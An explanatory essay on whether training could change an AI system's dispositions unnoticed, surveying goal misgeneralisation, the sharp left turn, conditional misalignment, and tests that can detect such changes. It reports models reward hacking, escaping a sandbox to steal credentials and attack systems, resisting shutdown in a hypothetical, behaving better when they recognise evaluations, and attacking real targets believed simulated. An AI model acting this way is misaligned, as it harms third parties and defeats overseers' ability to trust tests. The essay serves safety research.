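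The three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic could rule out the underlying model as the cause because its API, through which other companies' software uses Claude directly, was unaffected. Users who saw only Claude Code's answers had no direct way to tell a changed prompt from retrained weights.

Anthropic has since committed to running a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. It also plans to use a more gradual rollout for changes that might reduce quality, and to have more of its staff use the public version of the tool.

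## Whether an AI system's dispositions could change unnoticed

After each surprising update to ChatGPT and Claude Code, the developer could look for the cause among the things it had changed. A mechanism swap might leave no such clue, because training could change a disposition while the data, the reward and the scores all stayed the same. The argument that this could happen has four premises:

- Several mechanisms can produce the same good behaviour during training.
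- Training sometimes replaces one of these mechanisms with another.
- The replacement can act differently on unfamiliar inputs.
- Developers check dispositions mainly on familiar inputs.

If all four hold for the mechanisms behind a disposition such as honesty, it could change without anyone noticing. This establishes a possibility but not how likely it is. The probability of such a change in one round of training is

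s · w · m,

where s is the probability of a swap in a mechanism behind the disposition, w is the probability that a swap makes behaviour worse in situations that matter, and m is the probability that the tests miss it. With s = 0.1, w = 0.5 and m = 0.6, the result is 3 per cent. Over ten independent rounds, the chance of at least one such change would be about 26 per cent. These values are only illustrative. Nobody has measured s for a disposition in a large model, and it could be very small, especially if training tends to converge on one mechanism.

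Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give assurance of safety. They also give a reason to expect that more than one mechanism could produce good behaviour. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a rule of thumb that produces compliant behaviour on most training inputs may be much simpler than the values themselves. They add that a little further training can undo current safety training, which suggests that safety training makes only shallow changes.

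One objection to seeking a better theory of training is that trial and error has worked well so far. One reply is that engineers built early steam engines without much theory, but needed thermodynamics once higher pressures began to cause fatal accidents. The comparison supports seeking a better theory, but it is not evidence that AI systems' dispositions undergo mechanism swaps.

### The sharp left turn

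In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022) predicts that an AI system's abilities will at some point start to work well far outside its training, but its alignment will not carry over. Soares calls this the sharp left turn.

The reasoning is that many different training tasks reward accurate beliefs and effective plans, so systems with very different training should end up with similar general abilities. Those abilities could serve almost any goal, and no equally strong pressure leads the systems to the goal their developers intended. Soares compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and hunger and sexual desire helped them do so. When people became able to understand this, they invented contraception rather than adopting reproduction as their aim.

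In Soares's example, a developer trains a system in many games and simulations to follow instructions, to let certain characters remove it from the game and to answer moral questions correctly. Every test goes well, but then the system's abilities improve sharply and it starts to resist shutdown. Soares expects the earlier good results to create a false sense of security, and acknowledges that sceptics of this view will probably remain sceptical until it is too late.

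The prediction combines three claims, any of which could be false: a system's abilities will extend to many new fields, perhaps all at once; alignment methods that used to work will fail during this change; and people will not intervene successfully, because they notice too late or cannot find a solution in time. A mechanism swap is one way alignment methods could fail, but it can happen without a jump in ability.

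In *Sharp Left Turn*, Samin suggests that a network early in reinforcement learning may be a loose collection of heuristics that together roughly pursue some goals. A more coherent agent would score higher, so training might replace the heuristics with one, in much the same way as in grokking. Training would favour the agent's greater ability, but would not favour an agent with the same goals as the old heuristics. Samin admits to not having worked on the problem and not understanding it well.

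Scores would rise in this scenario, so it is not a swap that leaves performance unchanged. Developers would see a better model and might see no sign that its goals had changed. The comparison with grokking is also incomplete. The modular addition experiments give no evidence that switching to a more capable mechanism changes a system's goals, because every sum has one right answer and the later mechanism followed the intended rule more faithfully.

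In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes reviews both sides of the debate and considers evolution a poorer analogy for training than a person's learning over a lifetime, with inborn drives in place of the reward that programmers design. Byrnes still expects surprises, such as when people whose taste for sweet food had served them well in prehistoric Africa went on to invent ice cream. The danger, in this account, comes from AI systems that can generate ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them without human help, because they would continually create options that their training never covered.

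### Agents that pursued the wrong goal

The classic evidence about learned goals comes from small agents in video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

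The agents could still get past the obstacles, so they had kept their skills but were pursuing something other than the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, as opposed to a failure of capability, in which an agent does nothing sensible. To define it formally, they compare two explanations of the agent's path through a level. The probability of the path τ if the agent is pursuing some goal is

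p(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R),

where R is a possible reward, η(R) is its prior probability and the sum runs over all the rewards considered. They calculate a similar probability for arbitrary fixed ways of acting that need not serve any goal. If the agent earns little reward but its paths are on average more probable under the first explanation, it has misgeneralised its goal. For example, a path with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.001 favours the goal-directed explanation by 20 to 1.

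In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although they had no use for the extra keys.

These experiments show that agents with different goals can perform equally well in training but behave differently elsewhere, and that testing them on new levels of the same kind would not reveal the difference. They do not show training replacing one goal with another. The agents misgeneralised consistently across random seeds, and the researchers did not report any agent that first pursued the coin and later switched to running right.

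### Large models that misbehave only in some contexts

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar gap in a large language model that had learned reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating. After safety training on chat-like prompts, the model behaved well on similar prompts but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, in which it takes actions over many steps. The model had learned to misbehave before the safety training, which corrected it only in some situations, so this gap did not follow a mechanism swap either.

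In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with more control over the data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of harmless conversations and programming examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code that nobody had requested. Earlier work had shown that training on the insecure code alone leads to misbehaviour well beyond coding, such as dangerous medical advice.

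With the mixed data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code. But when instructed in the system prompt to answer in the form of a Python string, models trained on 20 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time, and those trained on 90 per cent did so 25.0 per cent of the time. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was poisonous recipes, all for fish dishes. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

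Further training on good behaviour did not reliably solve the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. Some of these models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when the prompt contained cues related to code.

The misbehaviour appeared on prompts that resembled the harmful training examples, so it was not an off-distribution failure. It is evidence that a standard set of questions can miss a disposition that depends on context.

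The most relevant result on unnoticed changes compares one large model before and after further training. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the trained model broke out of its sandbox (the restricted environment meant to contain it), stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. The starting checkpoint never made such unauthorised attacks.

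The trained model appeared aligned in evaluations that had no clear grader and no chance to earn a high reward by misbehaving. The researchers say its misalignment was very hard to detect with normal behavioural evaluations. They found no evidence that the model tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the current task. A model's disposition can therefore change substantially during training without showing in many of the usual tests. But this training rewarded cheating, so the result does not show that a disposition can shift when training rewards the old and new behaviour equally.

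The evidence for the four premises therefore differs between small networks and large models.

| Premise | Small networks | Dispositions in large models |
|---|---|---|
| Several mechanisms produce the same behaviour in training | Direct evidence from behaviour and internal analysis | Plausible, but mostly inferred from behaviour |
| Training replaces one with another at equal performance | Clear cases, including grammar rules | No known case |
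| The replacement acts differently elsewhere | Clear cases | Inferred from small networks |
| Familiar tests miss the difference | Clear cases | Clear cases, but after training that taught misbehaviour |

Findings from small networks may not apply to large models. A small network trained on a grammar task can learn either of two rules, while a large model's honesty may depend on many mechanisms, so replacing one might have little effect. But several dispositions may share a mechanism, so a single swap could affect them all.

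Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) offer indirect evidence on this question in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They compared OpenAI models' scores on many alignment evaluations and found an average correlation of only 0.107 between evaluations. A single underlying factor accounted for 28.2 per cent of the variation, more than chance would produce. This suggests that alignment-related behaviours have something in common but vary largely independently. Because the study compared different models, it cannot show which mechanisms these behaviours share within a single model.

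### Continued rewards for good behaviour

One objection to the argument is that training keeps rewarding the disposition after any internal reorganisation. In a later post, Soares attributes a form of this objection to an imagined version of the alignment researcher Vivek Hebbar. On this view, every training update that makes a system more capable also carries some information about what its trainers value. If a new mechanism made the system lie in ordinary conversations, the loss would rise and training would correct it.

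Soares replies that many gains in ability may come from outside training, much as modern humans owe many of their abilities to culture rather than genes. That may be a good defence of the sharp left turn, but it does not apply to mechanism swaps, because they happen during training.

A better reply is that training can correct behaviour only in situations it includes. If two mechanisms act differently in one situation in a million, a further 100,000 training examples would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including one such situation. Rewarding honest answers to all the other questions would reinforce both mechanisms equally. The objection is therefore much stronger for common situations than for rare ones.

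The reward can also differ from what the developers want. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, argues that a truly aligned system might score lower than one that always told graders what they most wanted to hear. Continued training would then push the system away from honesty, even on familiar inputs. User ratings may have rewarded pleasing answers over honest ones in the GPT-4o update.

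There is some evidence that training can make good behaviour more durable. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction, then fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice. Its score on general alignment questions fell by 0.07, compared with 0.46 for a model without the earlier reinforcement learning. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. The comparison model had received no reinforcement learning at that stage, so the result does not show whether rewarding good traits made the difference or whether reinforcement learning in general did. The experiment also did not test whether the traits would survive long training that neither rewarded nor punished them.

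### Whether values are easier to learn than abilities

Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, disputes Soares's central claim. Millidge argues that judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Reward models, which judge answers, are often small additions to much larger models. Children know what they want long before they can get it. Language models also have plenty of data about human values, because people constantly discuss their values.

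Byrnes illustrates this view with an engineered plague, which most people oppose even though they have no idea how to make one. A system that had learned such preferences could apply them to actions far beyond its current abilities. Millidge adds that a system unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad, whereas uncertainty about how to achieve something is harder to deal with.

Some of this evidence is out of date. Millidge cited the general struggles of AI agents as a sign that acting in the world is harder than understanding values, but the model trained by Qi and colleagues carried out long sequences of actions to attack computer systems. Acting may still be harder for agents than understanding values, but that difficulty no longer keeps them from doing serious damage.

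The more basic difficulty is that a system can understand values without acting on them, a point Soares makes about models that answer moral questions well. In the diamond-in-the-vault example, a mechanism swap could change the network's reports without changing the information it holds. Millidge's argument gives more reason to expect that a system will represent human values well than that this representation will continue to determine its behaviour. Millidge also acknowledges not fully understanding how to instil values in an agent, and warns that an agent trained to satisfy a reward model could exploit the model's errors.

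### How far varied training helps

More varied training could leave few situations in which two mechanisms behave differently. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of CoinRun training levels and found that agents were much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of a level could find the coin anywhere in it, so training did not need to cover every possible position.

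Varied training data helps only if it separates the intended goal from its substitutes. The CoinRun levels had many different layouts, but agents did not learn to pursue the coin when it was always at the end of the level. In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues first trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, then varied its position within larger and larger regions. As the region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese placed at random, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. It is obvious how to vary the position of a coin or a piece of cheese, but developers may not know which features of their training data happen to go along with honesty.

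Jagadeesh and colleagues provide the best evidence that good dispositions in large models can spread beyond the situations used in training. They replaced 5 per cent of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded beneficial traits. The resulting model did better than one with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, and averaged 9.1 percentage points better across all 53. It was significantly better on 30 evaluations and significantly worse on three.

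When the conversations were only about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and reward hacking in code. The same kind of broad transfer that makes training on insecure code dangerous can therefore also promote good behaviour. The choice of reward was essential, because rewarding general helpfulness in the same varied conversations produced no significant improvement on any evaluation the researchers checked.

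This is strong evidence against the idea that good behaviour is usually confined to situations like those in training. It is weaker evidence that no important exceptions remain, because the evaluations measure average behaviour in situations that researchers thought to test.

A reader commenting on Byrnes's review argues more broadly for optimism, because developers can give language models a far more detailed specification of good behaviour than evolution gave humans, drawing on court decisions, philosophy and many personal stories. The reader argues that developers can also add whatever they find missing if each generation of models is only slightly more capable than the last. Byrnes replies that the worry is about AI systems that keep learning on their own, and that experience with models that don't learn this way can't show whether it is justified.

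### Swaps that improve a disposition

A swap could also improve a disposition. Grokking and some of the switches between grammar rules brought networks closer to the intended rule. Similarly, a system that told people what they expected to hear might switch to reporting the truth.

The effect of a mechanism swap on a system's honesty depends on whether the system was honest before. Suppose that 80 per cent of the possible replacement mechanisms would make the system honest in every situation. A random swap would then make an honest system dishonest one time in five, and a dishonest system honest four times in five. Developers try to release only systems that seem honest. The better their tests are, the more likely it is that a released system is honest and that a later swap could only make it worse. If the tests are poor, many released systems may have been dishonest from the start, and a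 swap could often make them honest.

### Whether abilities face the same risk

Mechanism swaps could damage abilities as well as dispositions. Some networks lost the ability to handle long texts as training continued, though a swap may not have been the cause. A system that became both dishonest and incompetent would be easier to detect and probably less dangerous than one that became dishonest but kept its skills.

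The Goodfire essay replies that a capable system can often repair its own abilities. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that answers to problems involving logarithms almost always start with the digit 2. When it uses such an answer to design a bridge, the calculation conflicts with other results or the design fails in a simulation, and the model can trace and correct the error. If it has instead learned to value making people dependent on it, no failed calculation exposes the problem, and whether it tries to change that value depends on its other values.

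This asymmetry between abilities and dispositions is plausible for an agent that can check its results and try again. It does not apply to a network that gives a single answer and receives no feedback, such as those that failed on long sums. The CoinRun agents show that an agent can also keep its skills without correcting itself, because their training varied the obstacles but not the position of the coin. Developers could reduce the asymmetry by varying the situations that test a system's goals as much as those that test its skills.

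People can also provide the outside check that an AI system's values lack. Some optimists expect humans to review each important discovery or decision, or expect AI systems to ask when they are unsure. Byrnes agrees that close supervision would make a large difference, but expects developers to build systems that do more of their work alone. Some also hope that a system with good motives will keep them as it learns, because it will use its abilities to serve those motives. Byrnes thinks the outcome is neither safe by default nor hopeless, and depends on how developers train such systems.

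## Tests that can reveal a change that on-distribution checks miss

Developers can't yet predict when a mechanism swap will happen, but they can make their tests more likely to detect one. They need unusual inputs, a second network for comparison or access to the network's internal state, because more held-out examples from the training distribution don't help.

### Disambiguating inputs

The most direct test uses inputs for which the candidate rules give different outputs, such as red squares for the shape and colour rules. If a network applies one rule consistently, 20 red squares are more than enough to detect a complete swap between two checkpoints.

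A changed disposition may show only in occasional failures, and then the number of trials matters. If a network fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still gives a clean result 5 per cent of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n when n is large.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95 per cent confidence |
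|---|---|
| 3 | 63 per cent |
| 12 | 22 per cent |
| 300 | 1.0 per cent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent |

After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 1 per cent, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. This limit applies only to the kind of input sampled. If only three of the 300 inputs separate the rival rules, the network could still fail on up to 63 per cent of inputs that do. Three hundred rewordings of one scenario count as fewer than 300 independent trials, since the network may treat them all alike. The result applies only to the checkpoint tested, so developers have to repeat the test after further training.

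Designing these tests also requires someone to think of the rival rules. In the bracket task, some networks looked only at the first bracket. Judged by accuracy alone, they could have seemed like an uneven mixture of the counting and nesting rules. Li and colleagues could distinguish this third rule when they grouped the networks by their outputs on individual sequences, because the networks that used it gave nearly identical judgments.

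### Disagreement on unlabelled inputs

Comparing outputs also works when nobody knows the right answers. A tester runs two checkpoints, or two networks trained from different seeds, on a large pool of unlabelled inputs and lists the inputs on which their answers differ. In the shape-and-colour example, the list would consist of red squares and blue circles, so even a tester who had never considered colour would see the conflict. This is useful for testing honesty, because people may be unable to check an answer but can still see that it has changed.

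If every question has one right answer, the disagreement between two networks gives a minimum error rate. At least one network is wrong wherever they disagree, so if they disagree on 12 per cent of inputs, at least one of them has an error rate of 6 per cent or more. The comparison does not show which one.

The method fails if the pool lacks revealing inputs. If one input in 10,000 is revealing, a tester needs about 30,000 inputs for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The method also misses flaws that the networks share, because the networks then agree with each other. This would happen if networks from different seeds all relied on colour. Comparing checkpoints of one run avoids this problem if only one of them has the flaw.

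Checkpoints can disagree for unimportant reasons, for example when two answers have nearly equal probability, so a tester needs to know how often neighbouring checkpoints normally disagree. A cluster of changed answers on one kind of input is better evidence of a swap than a small rise in the total number of changed answers.

### Training diverse models in advance

Ordinary training may produce the same rule from every seed and so leave alternative rules undetected. To find them, *Predicting is not Understanding* trains several models on the same data with a penalty for using the same features as one another.

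For each pair of models, the penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between their input gradients. A model's input gradient lists how strongly its output responds to a small change in each part of the input. If one model responds only to shape, with gradient (1, 0), and the other only to colour, with gradient (0, 1), the penalty is 0. If the second model instead responds equally to both, with gradient (1, 1), the penalty is 0.5.

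Image models could avoid this penalty by responding to different patterns of isolated pixels that never occur in real photographs, while giving the same answer to every real one. A second penalty therefore keeps the gradients close to the directions in which natural images vary. Estimating those directions requires unlabelled examples, ideally including the unusual kinds of image expected in use. If the examples were all red circles and blue squares, shape and colour would always vary together, and the second penalty would discourage a model from responding to shape or colour alone.

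Training can produce a set of models that fit the same data in different ways, and the number of such models indicates how loosely the data constrain what a model learns. In one experiment, three models gave identical answers to most training and validation questions about pictures while relying on different visual clues. Two other methods from the same period train a pair of models to disagree as much as possible on unfamiliar inputs. *Predicting is not Understanding* argues that two models are too few, because its experiments on real images suggest that there are many more than two predictive features.

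Developers can then use the inputs on which the diverse models disagree as disambiguating inputs for the model they plan to deploy. They still need another way to decide which answer is right, such as off-distribution examples or knowledge of the subject. The method shows which mechanisms the data permit, but not which ones ordinary training is likely to reach. Training many copies of a large language model this way would be very expensive, and the alternatives found with a smaller model may differ from those of the large one.

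### Comparing internal states on familiar inputs

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) selected the ten best and ten worst of the 100 BERT runs on the word-overlap pairs in HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. They then compared the runs' internal states using only ordinary sentence pairs, to test whether familiar inputs were enough to tell the two groups apart.

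Brown and colleagues mainly used stitching, which feeds the output of one network's early layers into another network's later layers. If the two networks represent sentences in compatible ways, the combined network should still be accurate. They tried 190 combinations, and accuracy barely fell when the join was in the early layers. When the join was more than about three-quarters of the way through, accuracy still barely fell for networks from the same group, but it fell significantly for networks from different groups. The similarity measure CKA also separated the groups in these later layers, although the paper's description of which pairs scored higher conflicts with its definition of CKA.

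This is good evidence that familiar inputs can reveal a difference that does not appear in ordinary test scores. Brown and colleagues used the HANS scores to choose the groups, so it is not a blind prediction. They did not try to sort the runs automatically. Even if stitching had divided the runs into two groups, it would not have shown which group used the shortcut.

Stitching should be easy to apply to two checkpoints of one run, because their units usually still correspond, but it could miss a swap. In the character-labelling task, a network's final second layer worked well with first layers from much earlier in training, even though the network had changed strategy in between. Stitching can also give a false positive if a network reorganises internally without changing any of its answers.

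Li and colleagues predicted off-distribution behaviour from familiar inputs in 270 small transformers trained on the bracket task. They looked for attention heads that respond to violations, which are points where a sequence has had more closing brackets than opening ones. For example, the third bracket in "())(" is a violation. They counted a head as hierarchical if its attention separated violations from other positions in at least 80 per cent of the sequences that contained both. Networks that had such heads when tested on familiar sequences usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones.

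Switching heads off showed that they did not always cause this behaviour. Some kinds had been suppressing the nesting rule, and in the grammar networks, switching off the predictive heads left off-distribution behaviour unchanged. A head that does not cause a rule can still predict it across many finished networks, but the head might remain after further training has replaced the rule. Li and colleagues compared separate networks, so it is unclear whether their method can detect a swap within one training run.

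Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, compare the circuits that an image classifier uses in different domains, such as different picture styles. Their score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes. Across 48 classifiers, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with off-distribution accuracy, compared with 0.58 for CKA.

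The 48 classifiers included four architectures and four training objectives, so they probably differed more than two checkpoints of one run would. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the chance of putting two networks in the wrong order is at most

σ²/(M·m²),

where m is the true difference between their average scores, σ is how much that difference varies between domains and M is the number of domains sampled. If m is 0.05 and σ is 0.1, getting this limit down to 5 per cent takes 80 domains. The benchmark behind the 0.88 figure has four. The method may do better than the limit guarantees, but the limit gives little assurance about small changes. The score also predicts average accuracy rather than the rule a network will follow.

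### Internal measures in language models

Results from language models are less encouraging. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) tested whether the geometry of a model's internal state predicts its loss on computer code, which was off-distribution for the models. One measure, roughly the number of directions that the final internal state uses, had a correlation of 0.83 with that loss. After controlling for other variables, the correlation was 0.12, and the measure did not improve predictions. Loss on familiar data was a better predictor, but it doesn't help detect a hidden swap because it would be nearly the same before and after.

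*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) proposes measuring how consistently a model uses the same circuit across examples, because a circuit that the model can reuse on an unlimited class of examples may be a better guide to performance than a finite benchmark.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* comes closest to a real prediction. According to Li and colleagues, it found that features that affect a model's answers on familiar inputs predict its errors on shifted inputs better than other features do. Predicting which answers will be wrong is useful, but it is less than predicting that a model will start to follow a different rule.

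Researchers can estimate the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity from singular learning theory, using only on-distribution data, though this usually takes many passes through the data. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) presents a related method that estimates the volume of nearby low-loss weight settings from a small number of samples. Researchers can use it to compare networks that generalise well with those that do not.

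A change in the coefficient suggests that something in the network may have changed, but doesn't identify what. The coefficient fell in the simulated mouse's network without a swap, and it would not have revealed the swap in the two-weight network. *Math for AI safety* adds that the coefficient's definition applies at a local minimum of the loss. During training, a network may instead pause at a saddle, a point from which the loss can still fall in some directions. The paper also notes that the underlying theory concerns generalisation within the training distribution, and lists a predictive theory of off-distribution generalisation as an open problem.

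None of these measures has yet predicted how a disposition such as honesty would change off-distribution in a large model. For now, they are more useful for choosing which checkpoints to test more closely.

### When tests become a distribution of their own

Safety tests can share features that real use lacks, such as invented companies or an obvious opportunity to cheat. A model that always behaves well and one that behaves well only in apparent tests will then get the same results, however unusual the situations the tests describe.

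This matters more as models get better at recognising tests. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute warns that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. The institute found that in 96 per cent of the runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones within a few months.

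Suppose a model behaves well in all 300 runs of a test but mentions in 96 per cent of them that it might be in an evaluation. Only the other 12 runs show how it acts when it does not mention this. If recognising a test could completely change its behaviour, those 12 runs would rule out only failure rates above about 22 per cent in unrecognised situations, rather than those above about 1 per cent. The model might also have recognised some of the 12 tests without mentioning it. If recognition made no difference, all 300 runs would count. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how recognition affects behaviour, which the 96 per cent figure does not measure.

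cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2. The company's investigators looked inside the model for signs that it treated an audit as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. They found strong signs in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. But cheema argues that the card gives little or no estimate of whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

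Two experiments suggest that the effect varies between models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating from 34 to 7 per cent of runs. With the earlier Fable 5.1, cheating fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used one kind of task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

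In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its success rate substantially. True and false descriptions moved the rate in opposite directions. A model can therefore fail a test because it misunderstands the test's purpose.

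Because the effect can go either way, testers can't apply a standard correction to a score. Recognition can also distort comparisons between checkpoints. Suppose a model cheats in 34 per cent of the tasks it treats as real and 7 per cent of those it recognises as tests. If an early checkpoint recognises 10 per cent of the tests and a later one recognises 90 per cent, the measured rate falls from 31.3 to 9.7 per cent. The model would seem to have become more honest, although its rate of cheating in each kind of task had not changed. A swap towards dishonesty could go unnoticed if recognition improved at the same time.

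Models can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

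One remedy is to make tests more realistic. AISI has built a tool that imitates deployment environments. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models simulated work as research assistants at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They also measured how well the models could tell evaluation from deployment, which helps in judging how far a finding of no sabotage applies to real use.

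Another remedy is to compare test results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI has started to track the gap between the two. The comparison doesn't depend on how convincing a simulation is, but it needs enough similar cases in real use, and the most dangerous situations may be too rare to provide them before harm occurs.
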